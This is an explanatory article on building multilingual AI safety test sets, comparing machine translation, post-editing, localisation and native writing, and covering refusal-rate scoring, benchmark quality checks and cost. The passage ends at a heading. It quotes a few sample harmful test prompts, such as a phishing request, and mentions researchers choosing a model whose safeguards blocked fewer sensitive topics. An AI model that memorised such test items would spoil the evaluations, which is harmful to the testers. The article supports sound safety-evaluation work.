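# Machine translation, human post-editing and native writing of safety test prompts: cost, quality and effect on refusal rates

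## What a translated safety prompt is and what it is used to measure

A safety prompt is a request, usually a harmful one, that a tester gives a language model to see whether it refuses. Testers send hundreds or thousands of these requests, label the responses and report a percentage. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *XL-SafetyBench* that the great majority of safety benchmarks are built in English, although people use the models in many other languages. To find out whether a model that refuses in English also refuses in Thai or Swahili, a tester needs prompts in those languages, which are usually translated from the English ones.

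A team that has 300 English prompts and wants scores in ten other languages needs 3,000 new prompts, and it must decide how much of the work to give to people who speak those languages. A machine translation system can produce all 3,000 without anyone reading them. Native speakers can correct the machine's output, translate the English themselves, adapt its references to the country, or write their own prompts without using the English. Government testers face the same choice. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with participants from Japan, Kenya, France and other countries, that tested how well model safeguards work across languages. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices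 for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

### Five routes out of English

In an invented example, a team wants a German version of a fairly mild prompt, "How do I fake a doctor's note to get out of jury duty?"

With raw machine translation, the team uses the system's output unedited. The system may well translate this sentence correctly. It may also choose a word for something a doctor has jotted down, which turns the prompt into a question about forging a doctor's jottings, and a model could reasonably reply with remarks about handwriting. Or it may drop the word "fake" and produce a fluent German question about how to *obtain* a doctor's note. This last error damages the test most, because the request is now harmless, a helpful answer is correct, and nobody who reads only the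 German will notice the mistake. Such errors are more likely in a low-resource language, one with little text available for training models, than in German.

Softening is a particular worry when the translator is a language model with safety training. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) includes an instruction for the model to preserve unsafe intent exactly when translating test items from English into Thai, and not to sanitise, soften, refuse, explain or add warnings.

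ISO (2017), the international standards body, defines post-editing as editing and correcting machine translation output. It distinguishes light post-editing, which aims for a text that is merely comprehensible, from full post-editing, which aims for one comparable to a human translation. According to ATC, a British trade association for translation companies, a revision of the standard is under way and keeps both levels. A light edit of the jury prompt would restore "fake" and supply *Attest*, the German word for a medical certificate, but might leave unnatural word order. A full edit would fix that too. In both cases the editor needs the English, because nothing in the softened version looks like a mistake.

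Commercial guidelines commonly instruct post-editors to change offensive or culturally unacceptable content. A safety test depends on that content, so the people who commission the translation have to tell translators to keep it. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had native speakers translate English prompts into twelve South Asian languages and told them not to remove or sanitise harmful intent and to flag untranslatable phrases.

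In human translation from scratch, the translator works from the English sentence and never sees a machine draft. ISO distinguishes this from post-editing by the texts involved. Post-editing involves the source, the machine output and the final version, whereas ordinary translation has no machine output. Guidelines also tell post-editors to keep as much of the machine's wording as they can, so a post-edited prompt is likely to stay close to the machine's phrasing and can keep a misreading that sounds fluent. A translator who works from scratch cannot carry over that error, but can make others and can soften a request just as a machine can.

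Authors often call both post-edited machine translations and fresh human translations "human-translated", so the label doesn't show which method they used. In the introduction to *All Languages Matter* (2023), Wang, Tu and colleagues write that professional translators translated the prompts in XSafety, an early multilingual test set. Their method section describes Google Translate followed by professional proofreading, which is post-editing. The proofreaders also adjusted sentences that did not represent harm properly in the target culture, which is localisation. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri list the same set as machine-translated. Readers can seldom identify the method from the finished text, because a careful post-edit and a fresh translation can look alike. For *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test set in English and Korean, Lee, Maurya and colleagues prohibited their contributors from using AI tools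 to generate or evaluate prompts.

Every version of the prompt so far has been about jury duty, but Germany has no juries of the American kind. A localised prompt changes the reference and keeps the intent. German citizens can be called to serve as *Schöffen*, lay judges who decide cases beside professional ones, so the localised prompt might ask how to fake an *Attest* to get out of serving as a *Schöffe*. A German could make this request, though it is not quite the same as the original, since a *Schöffe* serves for a term of years and an American juror often for a single trial. Some papers call this kind of adaptation "transcreation". Lee and colleagues had contributors identify the references tied to a place, translate the prompt into Korean, replace the American references with comparable Korean ones, and translate the result back into English as a check. In one of their scoring rubrics,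 for instance, an American military site became a Korean one.

Localisation changes both the language and the setting, so a team that compares the American original with the localised German version cannot tell which of them changed the score. Lee and colleagues therefore make four versions of each prompt that depends on local references. For the jury example, these would be English with the American court, German with the American court, English with the German court, and German with the German court. Comparing the two German-language versions isolates the effect of the setting, and comparing the two American-court versions isolates the effect of the language.

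In native authoring, writers work without an English source prompt. A German writer given the brief "forged medical documents" might never think of courts, and might more naturally ask about a website that issues sick notes for an employer without any contact with a doctor. Choi and colleagues give a stronger example from South Korea, where tenants may pay a very large lump-sum deposit, the *jeonse*, in place of rent. Translating generic English prompts will not produce a scam built on that system. The drawback of native authoring is that the German prompt has no English counterpart unless somebody translates it into English.

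In practice, researchers mix these routes. Choi and colleagues have a language model generate candidate prompts in the local language, and two native speakers per country choose among them, which is closer to native selection than to native writing. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes a test set that combines translated, localised and natively written prompts across twelve languages. A score from such a set averages over several routes, so isolating the contribution of human checking requires separate scores for each route.

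### From responses to a rate

The measurement works the same way however the prompt was produced. The tester sends the prompt to the model, and a judge labels the response. The judge can be a person but is now usually another language model. The tester then calculates the share of responses that received each label.

Machine translation can also be used on the model's responses before they are judged. Wang and colleagues translated non-English responses into English with Google Translate, as did Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. The latter considered safety easy enough to judge that the translation did not need to be of high quality. A score may therefore depend on raw machine translation of the responses even if native speakers translated the prompts with great care.

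The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. The unsafe rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of responses that the judge considers harmful. The two do not add up to 100%, because a model can respond safely without refusing. For example, when asked about the forged note, it might explain how to request a postponement from the court. Deng and colleagues label both such answers and outright refusals "safe". Pattnayak and Chowdhuri have a separate label for refusals, but their definition of "safe" also includes responses with a clear and appropriate refusal. A plain "I can't help with that" therefore fits both labels, and the refusal rate depends partly on which one the judge chooses.

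Some responses are neither refusals nor answers. Deng and colleagues call a response invalid when it is unrelated to the prompt or unnatural, such as incoherent text in a language the model handles badly. The reply about handwriting would count as invalid. Invalid responses matter in translated tests because both a bad translation and a model's weak grasp of the language can produce them, and how they are counted can decide the result.

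In an invented example, a team sends a model ten prompts in English. The model refuses seven, answers one harmlessly and gives harmful help on two. When the team sends the same ten prompts in German, the model refuses four, answers one harmlessly, gives harmful help on two and gives invalid responses to three, which don't address the prompt. *H* is the number of harmful responses, *I* is the number of invalid ones, and *N* is the total, here ten.

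| How invalid responses count | Unsafe rate | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe | *H* / *N* | 2/10 = 20% | 2/10 = 20% |
| As unsafe | (*H* + *I*) / *N* | 2/10 = 20% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Not at all | *H* / (*N* − *I*) | 2/10 = 20% | 2/7 = 29% |

The team can use the same responses to report that German is as safe as English, that it is two and a half times as dangerous, or that it is somewhat worse. The German refusal rate also changes, from 40% (4/10) over all responses to 57% (4/7) when the team excludes the invalid ones. It could reach 80% if the judge can only answer "safe" or "not safe" and the team counts every "safe" as a refusal.

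An irrelevant answer harms nobody, which is a reason to count it as safe, but it is also no evidence that the model would have refused if it had understood the prompt, which is a reason to exclude it. Counting it as unsafe is harder to defend if the rate is meant to measure harm, though it does penalise a model for failing to respond properly. Deng and colleagues divide unsafe responses by all responses, so invalid ones stay in the denominator and lower the unsafe rate. Wang and colleagues also divide by all responses, but on most of their prompts the judge can only label a response safe or unsafe, so an invalid response is counted under whichever label the judge chooses. Choi and colleagues keep irrelevant and incoherent replies in the denominator and report the share of such replies separately. For a second part of their test, on cultural sensitivities, they compute the rate over relevant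 replies only. Publishing the invalid share seems the best practice, because readers can then calculate the rate under the other conventions.

Even a separate figure for invalid responses does not show what caused them, but benign control prompts can help. These are harmless requests worded similarly to the harmful ones, such as "How do I ask my doctor for a note to be excused from jury duty?" Lee and colleagues pair every harmful prompt with one. A model that refuses the control is over-cautious. If it answers the control with nonsense, the problem is the translation or the model's command of German, and its apparent safety on the harmful prompt means little. The control has to be translated by the same method as the harmful prompt, because a clean human translation of the control is little help in judging the effect of a garbled machine translation of the harmful prompt.

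### Comparability and local validity

A parallel set is a test set in which every prompt has a counterpart with the same meaning in each language. Deng and colleagues, for example, have 315 English prompts and 315 counterparts in each of nine other languages. This makes scores comparable across languages, because if the requests are the same, a difference between the German and English scores has to come from how the model (or the judge) handles German. Natively written German prompts might be harder or more blatant than the English ones, and the scores would then differ even for a model that treated both languages identically.

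The competing aim is local validity, meaning that the prompts resemble requests people in the country would make and that would do harm there. *BabelSafe* (2026) bases its test on regional AI regulations, arguing that local rules and norms define what safety requires and that translation cannot fully capture it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translated English benchmarks introduce translationese (wording that sounds translated) and shifts in meaning, and may miss harms that have no English analogue. It says these problems strengthen the case for natively written tests.

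Faithful translation can even remove the harm from a prompt. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia is an insult for people of Asian descent who the speaker thinks have adopted Western values. An accurate German translation of the word refers to the fruit. Yong and colleagues also want tests to reflect how people write, including switching languages mid-sentence and typing Arabic in Latin letters, which professional translators normally don't do.

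Some designs combine shared and country-specific topics. Choi and colleagues use 25 harm topics that are the same in every country and 25 that are specific to each. The shared topics allow a looser comparison between countries than a parallel set does, because the prompts under them mention each country's own banks, platforms and laws.

The team with 300 prompts therefore has to decide what its scores are for before it pays for checking. If it wants to know whether the model treats a request the same way in ten languages, it needs a parallel set of prompts, and an editor who restores "fake" to the German sentence improves the measurement. If it wants to know how the model will behave with German users, editing helps much less, because hardly anyone in Germany has reason to ask the jury question, however good the German is.

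## How published test sets were translated, edited and checked

Most teams that publish a translated test set describe its construction in a paragraph or two, and a few add an appendix. The table below draws on six of these descriptions. MultiJail (Deng and colleagues) and XSafety (Wang and colleagues) date from 2023. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) introduced M-ALERT, which is much larger and covers only European languages. *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduced CompositeHarm, which covers five Indian languages. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers seven African languages, and *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten.

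| Set | Languages besides English | Prompts per language | Source of prompts | Who translated | Who checked | Share checked | Stated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail (2023) | 9 | 315 | OpenAI's GPT-4 report; Anthropic's red-team dialogues | Native speakers | Other native speakers | Random subset | Target above 97% |
| XSafety (2023) | 9 | 2,800 | Mostly a Chinese safety test set | Google Translate | Professional proofreaders, two rounds | All, then a random 10% | Over 99% of the 10% passed |
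| M-ALERT (2024) | 4 | About 15,000 | ALERT, an English set | Best of three machine systems | Scoring software; human raters | All by software, a subset by people | Mean human score 0.95 out of 1 |
| CompositeHarm (2026) | 5 | 280 | AttaQ and MMSafetyBench, two English sets | NLLB, a machine system | Student reviewers | All | None |
| TukaBench (2026) | 7 | 986 (643 in isiXhosa) | JailbreakBench; new English prompts by writers in Nigeria | Google Translate; another model for Yoruba | Native-speaker editors | All by one editor, 50 per language by two | None |
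| AfriGuard (2026) | 10 | About 2,000 | Grok 3, a language model | Google Translate | Native speakers | All | None |

Only the MultiJail team began with human translators. LinguaSafe, which covers twelve languages, would not fit these columns because only some of its prompts are translations, and a pass rate for those would not apply to the rest.

### Pass rates, scores and edit rates

For a pilot study, Deng and colleagues used raw Google Translate output for 15 English prompts in 30 languages. They switched to native speakers for the full set because they thought noisy translations might make the evaluation inaccurate. A separate group of native speakers then checked a random subset. The team aimed for a 97% pass rate, which would allow about nine faulty prompts among the 315 in each language.

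GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 3 of the English prompts (0.95%) and 11 of the Chinese ones (3.49%). The nine bad translations tolerated could account for that difference of eight prompts. In Bengali, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 40 prompts (12.7%), a gap too large for nine bad translations to explain.

Wang and colleagues report that their proofreaders changed 15.5% of the machine translations in the first round and 3.4% in the second, at a total cost of 3,000 US dollars. So about one translation in thirty still had something to change after a professional pass. The 15.5% is not an error rate for Google Translate, because the proofreaders were also adapting prompts to local ideas of harm, and the figure counts restoring the word "fake" the same as moving a comma. It also combines languages such as French and Bengali, and Google Translate probably did worse in Bengali.

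Thirteen of XSafety's fourteen categories come from a Chinese test set, from which the team first removed prompts tied to China. So 2,600 of the 2,800 English prompts are corrected machine translations. When a model does better on XSafety in English than in Chinese, it may be doing so on prompts that contain translation errors.

M-ALERT contains about 60,000 translations, far more than the other sets, and Friedrich and colleagues automated most of the work. They first tried general language models, which often answered in English or responded to the prompt instead of translating it. They then translated every prompt with three dedicated translation systems and selected the version that scored highest on COMET, quality-estimation software that doesn't need a human reference translation. Google Translate produced 67% of the selected versions. The researchers dropped the 0.2% of prompts for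 which no version scored above 0.5 on COMET's scale from 0 to 1. A second program scored the results independently, and people rated a subset.

The average human rating was 0.95 out of 1. Unlike a pass rate, an average doesn't reveal how many prompts were faulty. A subset could average 0.95 because every translation has a small flaw or because one in twenty is useless.

One example in the paper shows how a doubtful translation can pass review. The English prompt asks for a fake news article about Donald Trump, while the German version omits "news" and asks for *einen gefälschten Artikel*, a forged article. Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote a joke story for the English prompt and refused the German one. Friedrich and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand, judged the translations accurate and attributed the difference to the model. A German reader might disagree, since forging an article sounds more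 like a crime than making up a news story does. In the propaganda category, which includes this prompt, 55% of the model's English answers were safe, compared with 97% of its German ones. The Spanish, French and Italian figures are also above 90%, so one German phrase cannot explain the gap, though the other translations may have changed the meaning in a similar way.

For CompositeHarm, Shukla and colleagues produced 1,400 translations with NLLB, an open translation system designed for low-resource languages. Student reviewers compared each translation with the English and refined it, checking the meaning, the cultural fit and whether the wording tricks of the original attack had survived. Shukla and colleagues do not report how many reviewers there were or how much they changed.

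Without those figures, some of the results are hard to interpret. Asked in Kannada how to write a phishing email, one model replied with remarks about the silk and sandalwood of Karnataka. Shukla and colleagues take this as a failure to recognise harmful intent. A translation that had lost the question could also explain the reply, and the test has no benign control prompts to help tell the two apart. The share of answers that were neither refusals nor harmful was similar for the Kannada prompts (57.5%) and the untranslated English prompts (56%), which is some evidence that the problem lies with the model.

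### TukaBench: correcting every draft

Akinode and colleagues post-edit machine translations of JailbreakBench, a widely used English set of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, including a request for a guide to cheating in online exams. They use Google Translate for Hausa and AfriqueQwen-8B, an open model adapted to African languages, for Yoruba. They use a different tool for Yoruba because Google Translate does not reliably keep its diacritics, the accents and dots that distinguish one word from another, and commercial language models often refuse to handle harmful requests.

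Quality-estimation software then scores the draft from 0 to 1. According to the paper's main text, the editor sees a flag (low for scores under 0.50, high for 0.65 or more) and can spend more effort on weak drafts. According to the appendix, a second translation system redoes any draft under 0.50 before an editor sees it. Both may be true. The paper does not report how many drafts scored under 0.50.

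Next, a native speaker hired by the team through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, compares the draft with the English, lists the errors and types a corrected version. Editors look for mistranslations, bad grammar, untranslated words, awkward phrasing, dropped or invented content and cultural mismatch. Because they also correct awkward phrasing, the task is closer to full post-editing than to light post-editing. Editors get a written guide with worked examples of each kind of error and an instruction not to change the underlying request. Each prompt takes about four to six minutes to edit.

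The harmful JailbreakBench prompts also have a localised version. Two native speakers rewrite the English for African settings. One new prompt, for example, is about how schools in Uganda cheat in national exams. An editor then corrects a machine translation of the new English text and changes names where necessary, such as replacing a Nigerian city with a Kenyan one in the Swahili version. This takes seven to ten minutes.

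Another 343 prompts come from writers in Nigeria who worked in English and had not seen JailbreakBench. Before translation, the team removed those that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, trivially refused. This deliberately made the set harder, so models probably refuse fewer of the remaining prompts in every language, including English, independently of any effect of translation. Six of the seven languages also have a version of these prompts that mixes the local language with English. AfriqueQwen-8B drafted the mixed sentences, and one bilingual editor per language rewrote those that sounded unnatural.

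The checking is less thorough than the editing. The researchers look at ten random prompts from each batch, mainly to see that the editor has filled in the fields and adapted what needed adapting. The lead author also reads Google Translate's English back-translations of the localised prompts. This is a reasonable way to confirm that local details, such as a Kenyan city, are in the right place, but it is weaker evidence about wording, because machine translation can turn a clumsy or slightly wrong phrase into smooth English.

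According to the main text, two translators per language corrected the drafts. They divided the work, with one editing 350 prompts and the other 343. Both edited the same 50 prompts, so about 8% of the 643 prompts had a second editor. Software compared the two versions of those 50 prompts and flagged any pair that scored below 0.5. The paper doesn't report the scores or the number of flagged pairs.

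A more serious inconsistency is that the main text and the appendix differ on how editors treated the benign JailbreakBench prompts. According to the main text, editors kept the Western setting in both the harmful and the benign prompts. Under the instructions in the appendix, they were to keep Western names in the harmful prompts and replace them in the benign ones. If the editors followed the appendix, a benign prompt differs from its harmful partner in setting as well as intent, so either could cause a difference in refusals between the two.

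### AfriGuard: rating every translation

Azime and colleagues involve people at more stages than Akinode and colleagues do, but mostly ask them for judgements. First, xAI's model Grok 3 writes about 500 English scenarios for each language, set in countries where people speak that language. The team chose Grok 3 partly because other models' safety mechanisms sometimes blocked sensitive topics. One scenario for Swahili concerns fraudsters who pose as aid organisations for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

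Three native speakers rated each scenario for plausibility and cultural authenticity on a five-point scale. A rating of 3 or more counted as good, which is a lenient threshold. At least 98.8% of ratings were good for nine of the ten languages, compared with about 85% for Wolof. When raters doubted a scenario, the team discussed it with them and looked for news articles or Facebook posts about similar events.

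For each scenario, Grok 3 then writes two safe prompts and two unsafe ones. In the Goma case, one safe prompt is a question about the legal requirements for registering a charity there, and one unsafe prompt is a request for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. Native speakers label each English prompt as safe or unsafe, with near-perfect agreement. Grok 3 also writes a suitable answer to every prompt, and Google Translate turns the scenarios, prompts and answers into the African language.

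Native speakers review the translations last. According to the paper, they check accuracy, naturalness, cultural context and whether the safe or unsafe intent has changed, and the team revises translations that need it. The annotation guide describes the simpler task of rating each translated prompt as Good or Bad. A translation is Bad if it fails to preserve the meaning, for instance by dropping or adding words, or if it has missing or wrong diacritics. Naturalness is not among the guide's criteria, so a stiff but accurate translation would count as Good. In practice, the review is closer to light post-editing than the paper's description suggests.

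This rating matters because each translation keeps the safe or unsafe label of its English prompt. If Google Translate had turned the phishing request into a question about how to recognise a phishing email, the Swahili prompt would still be labelled unsafe, and a helpful answer would count as a failure, unless a reviewer had marked the translation Bad. Azime and colleagues do not report how many translations the reviewers marked Bad or how many the team revised.

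Reviewers also miss errors. In the paper's Swahili example, the sample answer about registering a charity includes a list of its "promoters", meaning its founders. The machine translation uses the wrong sense of the word: *watangazaji*, which ordinarily means announcers or broadcasters. Catching such mistakes is a main purpose of the review, though this one doesn't affect a refusal test because it is in a sample answer and not in a prompt.

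### What "human-verified" can mean

All six teams could call their sets human-verified, though their checks differed. In XSafety, CompositeHarm and TukaBench, someone read every machine translation and could rewrite it. In AfriGuard, someone rated every translation and the team revised those that needed it. In MultiJail, a person translated every prompt and a second person read some of the translations. In M-ALERT, people rated some of the machine translations and only software checked the rest.

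An editor who compares every draft with its source would probably restore the word "fake" to the softened jury prompt. A rater who can only choose between Good and Bad would probably choose Bad, and someone else would then have to fix the prompt. Under a spot check, most likely nobody would look at the prompt, so it would stay as it is.

Spot checks are better at estimating the number of errors than at removing them, and a small one does not estimate very well. In an invented example, ten of 315 translations are faulty and a checker reads 30 at random. The chance that all ten faults escape is

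(285/315) × (284/314) × … × (276/306) ≈ 0.36.

The checker has about a one-in-three chance of finding no faults, in which case the team can truthfully report that every translation in the sample passed. On average, the checker finds about one of the ten faults, so about nine stay in the test if the team corrects only what the checker found.

The word "verified" may also refer to the content of the prompts rather than their translation. Akinode and colleagues write that people verified the prompts GPT-5 generated for UbuntuGuard, a set for ten African languages, but this description leaves open whether anyone corrected the translations. The labelling of TukaBench is also a problem, because its abstract refers to human translation although every prompt in an African language began as machine output.

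Readers could interpret these labels more easily if papers reported what the checkers did. Wang and colleagues give an edit rate but not the editing time. Akinode and colleagues had editors list the errors in every draft and report how long editing took, but they give no edit rate. Friedrich and colleagues say how many prompts they rejected. Azime and colleagues say that the final number of prompts varies by language because of quality filtering and refusals by Grok 3, but they do not give separate counts for the two causes or say how many prompts were dropped for bad translation.

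The most useful number for a refusal test would be the share of corrections that changed what the prompt asks for. Wang and colleagues, Akinode and colleagues and Azime and colleagues all had people look for such changes, but none of them reports how many they found. A team that kept its machine drafts could publish them beside the corrected prompts. Anyone who reads the language could then count how often an editor restored harmful content lost in translation, and a tester could run both versions to see whether the refusal rate changed.

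## What machine translation, post-editing and native writing cost

Machine translation alone costs very little. In *TransLaw*, Xuan and Kit (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate a Hong Kong court judgment of 11,585 words for about 39 US cents. At that rate, a team could translate 300 safety prompts of 20 words each into nine languages for less than two dollars. Almost all the money spent on a translated test set goes to the people who correct, translate or write the prompts, so the cost of each method depends on how much of their time it takes.

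### Post-edited machine output against human translation

*Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven ways of producing a translation, using 460 English passages translated into German and 1,175 Chinese sentences translated into English. Each text had four initial translations, two by different professional translators, one from a top-ranked machine system and one from a middling system. Professional editors and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google language model, each corrected copies of most of these translations. Expert raters then marked the errors in every version, and a formula converted the marks into penalty points, so a lower score is better.

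| Method | English–German score | Chinese–English score | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 3.79 | 2.05 | 1 |
| The same, with one human edit | 3.53 | 1.91 | 1.6 |
| The same, with two human edits | 3.70 | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| The same, with a Gemini edit | 2.76 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Best machine system, unedited | 3.30 | 2.22 | Negligible |
| Best machine system, with one human edit | 2.98 | 1.87 | 0.6 |
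| Middling machine system, unedited | 6.45 | 3.98 | Negligible |
| Middling machine system, with one human edit | 3.83 | 2.23 | 0.6 |

Liu and colleagues found that the best machine output with one human edit reached the top quality group in both language pairs, at an assumed cost of about 60% of a human translation from scratch. They based that figure on three earlier studies and internal statistics because their actual bills are confidential. A human translation revised by Gemini also reached the top group in both pairs, with no extra human cost. That method is riskier for safety prompts because the model may soften them.

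Serious translation errors do the most harm to a refusal test, and the results for these are less encouraging. When editors worked on the best system's German output, the share of passages without any error rose from 33.5% to 45.7%, but the number of major errors fell by only 4.3%, compared with 41.3% for the middling system's output. A team that starts from a very good system may therefore be paying mostly for small repairs. However, a serious error such as a missing "fake" is probably easier to notice in a one-sentence prompt than in a paragraph.

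The quality of human translation also varied a great deal. The other set of professional translations scored 2.80 in German, much better than the 3.79 in the table, and 5.63 in English, worse than the unedited output of the middling machine system. So the choice of translator can matter more than the choice of route. Liu and colleagues tested only two language pairs, both with plenty of training data, and they describe their texts as free of toxic content. Their results may not carry over to harmful prompts in languages with less training data, such as phishing requests in Bengali.

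### How much time editing saves

One of the three studies that Liu and colleagues cite for the 60% gives it little support. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 30 professional translators working from English into Czech. The translators made fewer changes to the output of better machine systems, but editing time had no straightforward relation to system quality. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research*, a trade-press report on the study, quotes its finding that translating from scratch "was not significantly slower than post-editing".

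Other studies found savings of very different sizes. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), translators produced 359 words an hour from scratch and 979 when post-editing, so post-editing took 37% as long. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019) compared post-editing of banking texts with translation using a translation memory, a database of earlier translations. Post-editing took 63% as long from German into French and 92% as long from German into Italian. The saving over translating from scratch may be larger.

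The assumed 60% falls within this range, but a team that budgets for 60% and gets the Italian result will overspend by about half. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of 18 professionals and six target languages, also found a saving in every language, but its size depended heavily on the language and the machine system. Automatic quality scores for the systems did not match the savings, so a team cannot predict its discount from a score and would do better to time a few editors on a few dozen prompts. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, notes that even translation companies lack a clear way to evaluate how the two services perform.

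Language models have probably increased the savings since then. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators 1,800 tasks to do either unaided or with one of 13 language models. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model made translators 12.3% faster, and the gains were four times larger for lower-skilled translators.

The cost of post-editing also depends on who does it. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators made about eight changes per 100 words of machine output, while experts in language technology made at least ten more. The study suggests that translators know and tend to follow post-editing guidelines. A larger volume of text is unlikely to lower the cost per word, because the professional editors in *QE4PE* (2025) did not become much faster as they worked through the task.

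### A budget for 2,700 prompts

Translating 300 English prompts of 20 words each into nine other languages means translating 300 × 9 × 20 = 54,000 words. Xuan and Kit use a rate of 12 cents a word for professional translation and 4 cents for editing. At these rates, translation from scratch costs $6,480 and post-editing costs $2,160. If post-editing instead costs 60% as much as translation, as Liu and colleagues assume, it comes to $3,888.

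Neither rate has a strong source. Xuan and Kit say the American Translators Association recommends a minimum of 12 cents a word, but they cite no document. The 4-cent rate comes from one vendor's price page, and Xuan and Kit do not say whether it covers correcting machine output. They calculate that machine translation plus editing cuts the cost of translating a court judgment by two-thirds. However, the translators in their study rated the machine output without editing it, so it is unknown whether 4 cents a word would have bought an acceptable translation.

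Professional translation can also cost much more than 12 cents a word. *A French Version of the OLDI Seed Corpus* (2025) estimates a cost of about €50,000 for 136,656 English words, or 37 euro cents a word. The researchers considered this too expensive and post-edited machine output instead.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report paying annotators $28 an hour for *TLUE*, a Tibetan test set. At that wage and the English–Hindi speeds, translation from scratch would cost $4,212 and post-editing $1,544. The post-editing figure assumes just over a minute per prompt, but the TukaBench editors, who also listed the errors in each draft, needed four to six minutes. At their pace, 2,700 prompts would take 180 to 270 hours and cost $5,040 to $7,560, roughly as much as translation from scratch at 12 cents a word.

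Reported times can be unreliable too. For *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026), a multilingual set of image captions, researchers paid students by the hour to edit machine translations. The researchers say that telling the students the job should take six hours biased the times the students reported.

XSafety was far cheaper than any of these estimates. Wang and colleagues paid $3,000 for two rounds of proofreading on 2,800 prompts in nine languages. That is 25,200 translations at about 12 cents each, or 6 cents per round. The money went to a data annotation company and probably doesn't cover the researchers' own time, such as their final spot check. If a proofreader earned $10 an hour, 6 cents would pay for 21 seconds. That is enough time to check a short prompt against its source and approve it, but not to correct many prompts. The proofreaders changed about one in six in the first round.

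| Basis of the estimate | Translation from scratch | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Xuan and Kit's rates, 12 and 4 cents a word | $6,480 | $2,160 |
| 12 cents a word, with editing at 60% as Liu and colleagues assume | $6,480 | $3,888 |
| 37 euro cents a word, with editing at 60% | €19,800 | €11,900 |
| English–Hindi speeds at $28 an hour | $4,212 | $1,544 |
| TukaBench editing times at $28 an hour | – | $5,040 to $7,560 |
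| XSafety's price per prompt, for two rounds | – | $321 |

The highest dollar estimate for post-editing is more than 20 times the lowest. Most of that difference comes from how long an editor spends on each prompt, so a quoted price is hard to judge without knowing the editing time it covers. Many safety prompts wrap the request in a story or role-play, which makes them longer. At 100 words per prompt, the estimates based on word counts would be five times as high. None of the estimates includes extra pay or support for people who read harmful text all day.

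### Where the savings shrink

Post-editing saves the least when the machine draft is poor, as it often is in a low-resource language. Gao and colleagues translated 22,963 multiple-choice questions into Tibetan. Experts approved 11.54% of the translations by Google Translate and 28.74% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. They approved 82.33% of Claude's translations after one round of correction and all of them after a second. Newer models may produce better first drafts.

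These rates cover the whole dataset. About half of its questions (11,435) are about safety, and every item went through both rounds of correction, but Gao and colleagues give no separate approval rates for the safety questions. These questions are also multiple-choice, so they are not requests that a model might refuse.

The experts could reject a translation that had the right meaning, because they also assessed specialist terms and cultural fit. In one example, they removed a phrase that a multiple-choice question did not need. The two language specialists and five annotators who made the corrections are authors of the paper. If they also approved the translations, the final 100% may only show that they were satisfied with their own work.

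If each round of editing costs 60% of translation from scratch, two rounds on a machine draft cost $7,776, which is more than the $6,480 for an unedited human translation. A fairer comparison adds one round of editing to the human translation, bringing its cost to $10,368. Starting with a machine draft then saves 25% instead of 40%. If the draft is so poor that the first edit takes as long as a fresh translation, there is no saving.

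Measuring the quality of the drafts can cost more than fixing them. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) puts the cost of one professional pass over 10,000 translated segments, with an error report on each, at about $48,920, or almost $5 per segment. At that price, reports on 2,700 prompts would cost about $13,200, twice as much as translating them from scratch at 12 cents a word. Marking each translation as good or bad should be much cheaper, but if an expert is already reading every prompt, the team might as well have them correct the translations.

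### What native authoring adds

None of these cost studies includes a price for native authoring, so a team has to estimate it from the separate tasks. The team has to recruit writers in each country who know how local frauds, drug sales or ethnic insults work, and fewer people know this than can translate. It has to brief them on what counts as harmful and how explicit a prompt should be. It also needs a taxonomy of harm categories for the writers to fill with prompts, adapted where laws differ. A second native speaker should then check that each prompt is plausible, harmful and different from the others.

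Writing time is probably the largest cost. A translated set needs 300 ideas, which the team can often take free from an existing English benchmark, whereas nine native sets need 2,700. Each extra minute per native prompt adds 45 hours, or $1,260 at $28 an hour. If each prompt takes 15 minutes to write and five to review, both of which are guesses, the work takes 900 hours and costs $25,200 before recruitment, briefing and the taxonomy. Fifteen minutes does not seem excessive, since the TukaBench editors spent seven to ten minutes on each localised prompt even though someone else had already supplied the idea.

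Native prompts are not parallel across languages, so to compare each language with English on the same requests, the team would have to translate the 2,700 native prompts into English, which would cost another $6,480 at 12 cents a word. Producing every native prompt in all ten languages would take 24,300 translations and cost $58,320.

A team could save money by writing fewer prompts, but its refusal rates would be less precise. At a refusal rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 300 prompts and about 10 with 100. A team could also have a language model propose prompts for native speakers to choose from, as Choi and colleagues did. This reduces the writing time but still requires recruitment, briefing and review.

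### Editing only the flagged prompts

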